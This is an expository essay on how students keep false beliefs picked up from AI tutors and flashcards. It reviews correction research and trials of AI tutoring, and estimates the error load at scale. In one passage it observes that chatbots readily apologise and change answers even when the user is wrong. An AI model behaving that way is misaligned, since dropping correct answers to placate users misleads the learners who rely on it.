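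The lost tag would produce that last figure, but the figure may overstate the effect. Someone who believes that mercury in vaccines is harmful, and can't remember what she read about it, may assume that the text agreed with her. In that case her belief affects her memory of the correction, as well as being affected by it. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference to the answers, but this doesn't show which one affects the other.

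A better explanation at the time of correction can help if the retraction leaves a gap in the student's understanding, but if the student later forgets that the claim was marked false, the correction should be repeated, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend. A student with a false card may need both. Participants in the Swire-Thompson study received full explanations, far better than "ignore card 14", and still drifted back toward their false beliefs.

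Some people keep using false information because they don't believe the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) in which people read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and later that they weren't. Over 40% of those who remembered the correction didn't accept it, and they used the false detail about as often as people who had never read a correction.

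When a story retracts an earlier report, it isn't unreasonable for a reader to keep believing the original, because the two reports conflict and the reader has to choose. A student is in a similar position when a classmate contradicts her chatbot. She has no particular reason to side with the classmate, especially if the chatbot's version fits everything else she knows about communists.

### How much influence is left on average

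In the fire experiments, students read a story in which the false fact explained almost everything, so its influence after a correction may have been at its strongest there. Walter and Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies and found that the remaining influence was small, with a correlation of −0.05.

In their analysis, corrections worked less well when the falsehood had been repeated, when it came from a credible source, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions apply to a student who trusted her chatbot and reviewed the card for weeks before anyone corrected it, so the average of −0.05 is probably too optimistic for her. But the studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the comparisons don't prove that repetition or delay caused the weaker results.

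Corrections worked better when they were coherent, which fits the idea that a retraction leaves a gap that needs filling. They also worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. This suggests that an AI tutor should retract its own mistakes, but I expect the benefit of hearing the correction from the same source to be smaller for chatbots.

Readers can infer that a newspaper had strong reasons for withdrawing its own story, because the admission is embarrassing. A chatbot readily apologises and changes its answer, sometimes when the user is wrong, so its retraction is weaker evidence that the original answer was wrong.

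### The dispute over science corrections

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies on false claims in science. They wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, "not successful". Other researchers then challenged how the pair had arrived at their average.

The dispute is over whether to compare corrected students with students who saw the error and got no correction, or with students who never saw the error. In the invented flashcard experiment, 27 of 100 students who had studied the wrong card wrote "the Soviet Union" a week later, compared with 9 of 100 who had never seen it. Suppose another 100 students studied the wrong card and then received a correction, and 18 of them wrote "the Soviet Union". The correction prevented nine errors, but the group still made nine more than it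 would have without the card.

Researchers call the first number the *correction effect* and the second the *persistence effect*. Chan and Albarracín counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then combined them. In the flashcard example, +9 and −9 average to zero, even though the correction undid half the damage.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, compares this to judging a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five has lost five pounds and also missed the target by five, but nobody would average the two and conclude that the diet did nothing. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that had published the meta-analysis. (This is Lucy Butler, not the Andrew Butler of the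 quiz experiments.)

The published figures use *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The table gives the results after Chan and Albarracín fixed some coding mistakes they had made in the data.

| Effect | Chan and Albarracín's figure | Simmons's figure |
|---|---|---|
| How much corrections reduced the false belief | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| How much of the false belief remained | −0.34 | −0.39 |
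| Both combined | 0.11, not reliably different from zero | The same |

The first two rows differ only because the two sides used different statistical models. A *d* of 0.39 means the average person who read a correction believed the falsehood less strongly than about 65% of people who didn't read one.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the combined figure in a published reply. They meant it to show whether corrections win out over misinformation, with zero meaning equal correction and persistence. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, and combining the two effects let the researchers use all the data. The two sets of results also seemed to have opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections may leave failed ones unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where little of the false belief persisted.

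Chan and Albarracín added in their reply to Simmons that their average shouldn't lead anyone to think corrections have no success. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which most readers would take to mean that corrections don't work. Their point about publication bias is a good reason to doubt both separate figures, but two biases in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out.

Lucy Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 later papers had misread the meta-analysis, while Chan and Albarracín counted 6. Much of the gap comes from papers that reported the combined result and concluded that debunking science claims doesn't work. Chan and Albarracín don't count these as misreadings because the papers referred to the combined effect, not the correction effect.

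Both sides accept that corrections reduce false beliefs about science but leave some in place. Simmons warns against quoting even his own separate averages because they mix very different studies, and the same warning applies to Walter and Tukachinsky's −0.05. On the same scale, the persistence that Chan and Albarracín found is more than three times as large as Walter and Tukachinsky's. A teacher can't use either estimate to predict how well a correction will work on a false flashcard.

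### Retractions, replacements and refutations

What a correction contains is easier to control than when it arrives. For the Khmer Rouge card, it could take at least four forms:

| Kind of correction | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| General warning | Some of the chatbot's history cards were wrong. |
| Retraction | The card about where Khmer Rouge leaders studied was wrong. |
| Replacement | They studied in France. |
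| Refutation | You may have learned that many Khmer Rouge leaders studied in the Soviet Union. They didn't. Pol Pot and several others studied in Paris around 1950, and took up communism in student circles there. |

The general warning helps only if she remembers which of her beliefs came from the deck. The retraction identifies the error, but if an exam asks the question, "the Soviet Union" is still the only answer she has. The replacement gives her a better answer but doesn't address why the false one seemed right, which was that it explained how these people became communists. The refutation gives a different explanation of how they did, much as arson did for the fire.

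*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews earlier work and concludes that refutations work better than simple retractions, and that long refutations appear to work better than one-sentence ones. It recommends an alternative explanation that is about as complex as the false one and accounts for as much. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong, and that it reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them.

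Teachers have used the same idea in *refutation texts*, which state a common misconception, say that it is wrong and explain the correct idea with evidence. For example, a refutation text on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains would call the myth false and then describe the evidence of activity throughout the brain. An ordinary textbook passage would describe only the activity and leave the reader to notice the conflict. According to *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women*, a recent meta-analysis found that refutations of scientific misconceptions work better than messages that don't refute them.

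One of the corrections in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study shows how a good refutation can address what made a myth plausible. It repeats the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm, states that the claim is false, and explains that there are two types of mercury. One is toxic and builds up in the body, while the body quickly gets rid of the type used in vaccines. A reader who has heard that mercury is poisonous can keep that true belief and see why it doesn't apply to vaccines.

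A refutation has to repeat the error, which looks risky because repetition can make a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). Some researchers therefore recommended starting with the fact, and others with the myth. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared these formats in four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* and found that the choice mattered little. Repeating the error may even help, because a reader who thinks of the false idea and the true one together can connect them. A student who learns "France" with no mention of the card's error may remember both answers but not that one replaced the other.

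### An AI that argues against a myth

A refutation text gives every reader the same argument, while a chatbot can ask why someone believes a myth and respond to that reason. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested whether the chatbot approach works better, and for how long.

Researchers recruited 375 adults online who believed at least one common myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains or that body language easily gives liars away. Participants rated 16 such statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. A third then discussed that myth in three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that was given their explanations and told to challenge the myth. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the same subject. The rest chatted with the model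 about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

These are the average ratings of the myth by people who completed every stage:

| Activity | Before | Just after | Ten days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook-style passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The first row alone doesn't show that nearly all of the gain lasted. Belief fell by 39 points and was still 34 points lower after two months, but it also fell by 14 points among people who had only chatted about unrelated things, such as cats. The researchers had picked out each person's most extreme rating, and extreme ratings tend to be milder the second time.

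Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI dialogue lowered belief by 37 points at first, 29 after ten days and 20 after two months, so a little over half of the initial effect lasted. The textbook passage's effect fell from 27 points to 12, so somewhat less of it lasted.

In the table, the gap between the dialogue and the textbook passage barely narrowed, from about ten points just after the session to about nine points two months later. Corbett and Tangen say the two had converged by then, since the difference was no longer statistically significant. With fewer people left in the study and very varied answers, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the gap had closed.

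It also isn't clear that the conversation itself helped. The textbook passage addressed the myth only indirectly, so it wasn't a refutation text, and the dialogue may have worked better because it said outright that the myth was false. Corbett and Tangen cite an experiment in which refutation texts that responded to each teacher's own earlier answers changed more minds than a generic one, so personal relevance probably helps. A fairer test would compare the dialogue with a well-written refutation of the same length.

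Even after the AI dialogue, the average rating stayed at or above 50, the middle of the scale. Some people gave up the myth, while others hardly changed their minds. Correcting one myth also did not reduce belief in the other fifteen, so a student who learns that one card was wrong may not become more suspicious of the others.

The participants were adults of all ages, nearly half with a bachelor's degree, who had probably believed their myths for years. A student who picked up an error from a chatbot last month may give it up more easily. But the study measured how true people thought a statement was, and a student who now rates "the Soviet Union" as doubtful could still write it in the blank if nothing else comes to mind.

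### Which errors leave a gap

Most of this research is about explanations of events or long-held myths, but much of what students learn from AI is neither. Suppose a flashcard gives 1973, instead of 1975, as the year the Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh. For many students, nothing else depends on the date, so removing it leaves no gap in any explanation. They may still forget the correction and return to the old answer, as people did in the quiz experiments. Giving them the right year and having them practise it should prevent most of that, and a long refutation would be unnecessary.

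How isolated an error is depends partly on how the student has used it. One student may know "the Soviet Union" only as the answer on a flashcard. Another may have inferred from it that Moscow must have backed the Khmer Rouge, and that their fall was therefore a defeat for the Soviet Union. In fact, China backed the Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union's ally Vietnam overthrew them. Correcting the card to "Paris" removes the second student's grounds for these conclusions but doesn't tell her to give them up. She also needs to learn about the roles of China and Vietnam.

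Retracting a false explanation of why something happens leaves the largest gap in a student's understanding. If an AI tutor teaches that seasons occur because the Earth moves closer to the Sun, and a teacher says only that this is wrong, the student still needs a way to explain summer. She will keep using the distance theory until she learns that the tilt of the Earth's axis changes how directly sunlight reaches each hemisphere. The fire experiments are closest to this case, though they tested people within about an hour and used an invented event that nobody could look up. A student can read a textbook, which would probably weaken the effect, but she has also had much longer to build on the mistake.

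Much the same is probably true of procedures, although none of these experiments tested them. Take the student whose tutor confirmed her false rule for subtracting negative numbers because it gave the right answer to (−8) − (−5). Telling her later that the rule is false doesn't give her another way to do the next problem, so she may use the old rule again. A useful correction would show her a problem where the rule fails, such as (−5) − (−8), and explain that subtracting a negative number means adding its opposite. She would then practice the new method on problems where the two methods give different answers.

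## What this means for using AI tutors with millions of students

A school that is thinking of giving its students an AI tutor would like to know how many false beliefs each student will pick up and keep. Nobody has measured this, but multiplying five inputs gives a rough estimate:

items studied × error rate × share of errors the student doesn't notice × share of those she retains × share of those nobody corrects

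The table works this out for a student who studies 1,000 AI-written items in a school year, or about 28 a week. An item could be a flashcard, a quiz question or a piece of feedback.

| Step | Input | If 1% of items are wrong | If 7% of items are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items she studies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Items with an error | 1% or 7% | 10 | 70 |
| Errors she doesn't notice | 70% | 7 | 49 |
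| Errors she retains for weeks | 20% | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Errors nobody corrects | 50% | 0.7 | 4.9 |

She would end the year with about one lasting false belief in the first case and five in the second. For a million students like her, the totals would be 700,000 and 4.9 million false beliefs.

Some of these inputs are better supported than others. The 7% comes from the audit of GPT-4's feedback on a statistics exam in Munich, which counted confusing comments as well as wrong ones. The 1% is a guess at how a good current tutor performs on ordinary school subjects. The 1,000 items and the 50% are assumptions, because no study has followed AI errors long enough to see how many someone corrects.

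The 20% figure is a judgement between two results measured after a week. Cantor and colleagues' participants still gave 5% of the invented answers they had read once, and Roediger and Karpicke's students remembered 61% of a passage after practising recall three times. Retention of a flashcard error probably falls between the two, depending on how often the student reviews it.

The 70% is also a judgement. People in the statistics chatbot experiment reported 15% of the errors. The remaining 85% is closer to an upper limit on the share they failed to notice, and the share they believed is smaller. At the other extreme, engineering students who had to judge every solution accepted only 8% of the wrong ones.

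### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. Some inputs have wider plausible ranges than others. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the 1% case.

| Input | Low value | High value | Lasting false beliefs per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% | 7% | 0.07 to 4.9 |
| Share retained | 5% | 60% | 0.18 to 2.1 |
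| Share not noticed | 8% | 85% | 0.08 to 0.85 |
| Share never corrected | 10% | 90% | 0.14 to 1.3 |

The error rate changes the answer most, by a factor of 70. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the trial behind the low estimate of that rate, which took place in five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages to students aged 13 to 15 who had made a mistake in maths. A human tutor checked each draft before the student saw it. The tutors later reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts.

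That figure leaves out any errors that tutors approved by mistake. LearnLM also received the full question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. A chatbot that writes flashcards about Cambodia from a one-line request gets none of this information.

Once a school has chosen an AI tutor, it can't do much about how often the tutor makes errors, so the share of errors that students remember matters most. Because memory depends on practice, mistakes in flashcard decks probably do more harm than mistakes in chats.

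The estimate is also an average, and the Munich errors were spread very unevenly. Five false beliefs per student could mean that everyone has a few scattered ones, or that half a class has misunderstood the same topic.

### What students gain

If the student also retains 20% of the correct items, she will remember nearly 200 true facts and one to five false ones from her 1,000 items. This overstates the tutor's benefit, because she would have learned many of the same facts from a textbook. Randomised trials are a fairer measure of the difference the tutor makes. Their results also include some of the harm, because students lose marks for false answers they learned from the tutor.

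Several recent trials found gains. One included 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students. For eight weeks, half the classes used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in about half their lessons. Students worked in pairs, and their teachers planned the lessons. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

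In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, which enrolled 7,200 students. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British students who revised for science exams with an AI platform called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students who revised as usual. This result is less certain because 31% of the students never took the final test, and more students dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group.

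The two-year Khanmigo trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools was less encouraging. Students seldom used the tutor, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with and without it.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the online side of their courses, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew them away from activities that were already helping them learn.

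False answers from the tutor can't explain the drop in grades, because few students used it. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement* (2026), Bartanen, an education professor, points out that only about 15% of the students with access tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tool had harmed only its users, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. Bartanen thinks the trial doesn't support its main claims.

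### What the trials didn't count

The main results of these trials are test scores, grades and participation, none of which measures how often students gave a false answer they had learned from the tutor.

Average scores can't reveal this harm because the expected effect is too small to detect. Suppose a student has five false beliefs from 1,000 items and takes a 50-question exam on the same material. On average, those beliefs would lower the student's score by about a quarter of a mark. If the standard deviation of students' scores is seven or eight marks, that loss is about 0.03 standard deviations. The true gain in Sierra Leone could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, a range too wide to detect such a small loss.

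So a trial can show that students are better off overall and still fail to detect their false beliefs. Whether that matters depends on the subject. A false belief that loses a history student a quarter of a mark is trivial, but a nursing student with one false belief about a drug dose could hurt someone.

Google kept the 113,344 messages that students and Gemini exchanged in Sierra Leone, so it could have checked them for errors. Its researchers used another Gemini model to sort the messages by whether they were on topic and how Gemini taught. They reported, for example, that 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions, but they did not report how many were false.

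In the 19-university trial, 1,157 students answered when asked what they disliked about the AI tools and how to improve them. About one in ten suggested making the responses more accurate. These students had noticed a problem, but their comments don't show what errors the other students missed.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on lasting errors. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half of the students could use ChatGPT. In tests without AI, these students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later.

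A week later the students also wrote a second essay without AI. Graders rated it on accuracy and other qualities, and the group that had used ChatGPT scored somewhat higher on all of them. If ChatGPT had taught these students many false ideas, their accuracy ratings should have fallen. But an average rating can rise while some students keep a particular error, and the graders did not trace mistakes back to ChatGPT.

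Few studies of AI tutors test students after a delay. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, audited 88 studies of tutors built on language models and sorted them by the strongest claim each could support. Only ten (11.4%) directly measured what human learners had gained, and only one (1.1%) showed that learning had lasted or carried over to new material.

Adak and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as failure rates, because many of the studies were not designed to measure learning. But even among the 34 that reported some effect on learners or their tasks, only one met the strictest standard. The audit also excluded work in which a model only writes questions, so it doesn't cover most AI flashcards and quizzes.

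### Study guides written by AI

An AI tutor responds to the student, but many students only ask a chatbot for a study guide and read it, which seems to help less. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), 273 psychology students at the University of Maryland read six passages. Some then reread the passages, some studied an outline written by ChatGPT, and some studied the same outline with 20 blanks to fill in, each with four options.

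Students who used the outlines enjoyed studying more but did no better on the final multiple-choice test than those who reread. Filling in blanks helped with test questions about the same details and made students less overconfident. A test a week later might have favoured the students who had to come up with answers, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's study, but Klopukh didn't run one.

The students also had better materials than they would have got on their own. ChatGPT wrote the blanks in March 2025, and Klopukh had to revise them extensively because some had no correct answer among the four options and others had options that were too similar. A student who makes her own guide in one click gets the unrevised version, and on this evidence her marks improve too little to make up for its mistakes.

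### How an AI error differs from a textbook error

Textbooks contain errors too, and an error in a popular textbook reaches far more people than one in a chat. But a printed error is easier to find and fix. If a class textbook says that the leaders of the Khmer Rouge studied in the Soviet Union, the teacher will see the same wrong answer in several essays and look for the cause. She can then tell the whole class which page to correct, and the publisher can issue an erratum.

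When an error is on only one student's flashcard, the teacher sees a single wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. The other students have different decks, so nobody can compare copies. The student often has the only record, and she may have deleted it. No publisher has a list of people who need the correction.

However, several students can receive the same AI error, as happened in Munich, where GPT-4 repeated a mistake about quartiles. A teacher who discovers that a chatbot has misled one student should therefore ask whether other students received the same wrong information.

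### Whether logs could beat print

The strongest counterargument is that software can keep a record of what it tells each student. A company that stores every message its tutor sends could search them once someone spots an error, find every student who received it and send them a correction the same day. An error in a printed book may stay there until the next edition, and copies of the old one may stay in classrooms for years.

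This is a good argument, but it depends on several things that don't yet happen routinely, including someone reading the logs. In the 19-university trial, Li, Bray and colleagues interviewed all 25 instructors who had used AI, and four of them mentioned using chat logs to see where students were struggling. An instructor who reads logs for that purpose might also notice false explanations, though none of the reported comments mentions this.

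The company also has to know who received each message. Google removed personal details from the Sierra Leone transcripts to protect students' privacy, and pairs of students shared tablets. Its researchers could have found a false explanation in the transcripts but couldn't have identified the students who read it. A school that wants to notify students has to keep their names attached to the messages for at least a term, which gives them less privacy.

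Finally, the school needs access to the records. When a student makes flashcards with her own chatbot account, the company may have a copy, but her teacher doesn't.

None of these trials tested whether such notices work. Research on corrections suggests that a notice should be a full refutation of the error, not just "one of your flashcards was wrong". Frequent notices could also make students doubt true things, as seems to have happened in *Memory and truth*, so a company should probably save them for errors that matter.

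### Which precautions are worth taking

Checking answer keys before students see them has the best support, because it lowers the error rate, the input with the widest range. It also takes little time per student when many students use the same quiz. A teacher can check 20 answers once for a class of 30, while checking 30 private decks would take 30 times as long.

Checking every message from a live AI tutor is harder, but the British trial with LearnLM shows that it is possible. The human tutors sent 74% of its drafts without any edits, and they mostly changed the rest to adjust the pace or tone rather than to fix facts. Most of the tutors (82%) chose supporting several students at once as the most useful thing about LearnLM.

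A school that can't check every item can check a random sample. If 1% of a tutor's items contain an error, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling wouldn't catch most individual mistakes, but it would show whether the tutor's error rate is closer to 0.1% or 7%, and that rate is the most important input to the estimate.

The evidence is weaker for grounding a tutor in vetted material, such as a textbook or the teacher's notes. Nearly all the chatbots in the *EduWild* conversations had reference files attached, but errors still appeared. LearnLM's very low error rate suggests that giving the tutor the answer to the exact question a student is working on helps more than attaching a whole syllabus, but the trial didn't compare the two.

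Grounding can also make errors harder to notice. One student in the 19-university trial liked that the tools were "built around the class content" and said this increased their trust. That trust is well placed if the tutor follows the material closely, but it makes the student less likely to check for the occasional error.

The evidence is mixed on Li's suggestion, made after the statistics chatbot experiment, to keep chatbots out of a course until students have learned the basics. In Sierra Leone, students who started out better at maths gained more from Gemini. All of the gain came from grade 8, where scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 students did slightly worse than their comparison group. Grade 8 covers the same topics as grade 7 in more depth, so the older students were mostly seeing them for the second time. But the two grades differ in other ways, and only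 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7.

A more direct test gave the opposite result. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam with a textbook. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some only after first reading on their own, and some not at all. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

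These results don't necessarily conflict. Early access to a tutor may help students learn more overall while also exposing them to errors when they are least able to spot them, and an exam score reflects only the combined effect. Delaying access would do more harm than good if the tutor were accurate, but it might be worthwhile if the tutor were wrong 7% of the time on new material.

Quizzing students later on the items they got wrong is the safest option, because it is useful whether or not the first answer came from an AI. The evidence from AI tutors is more tentative than Metcalfe and Miele's laboratory result. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee a week after they had practised maths on a computer. The most encouraging results came when the AI tutor was part of *mastery* practice, in which students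 must show they can do one kind of problem before moving on. The gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated in material the students had practised.

A later quiz can correct an error only if its answer key is right. If the same model writes the flashcards and the quiz, it may make the same mistake in both, and the quiz then gives the student more practice at the wrong answer. A quiz from the teacher or a textbook avoids this.

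### What official standards require

Governments have begun to set rules for AI in schools, but the rules are vague about accuracy. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems that evaluate what students have learned as high-risk. The rules for these systems, which the EU is phasing in, require an "appropriate level of accuracy", instructions that state how accurate the system is, and automatic logging. The act sets no maximum error rate. A chatbot that only writes flashcards for a student probably doesn't count as high-risk.

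England's Department for Education has published product safety standards for generative AI in schools. They focus on matters such as harmful content, security and data protection, and don't set a limit on factual errors.

A single limit on errors would be hard to set because a model's error rate varies so much between topics and kinds of task. Schools could instead ask a supplier for the results of a recent check on a random sample of its quiz keys, explanations and feedback, broken down by subject. They could also ask how students report a mistake, who reads the reports, and whether the supplier can find and contact everyone else who received the same wrong answer.
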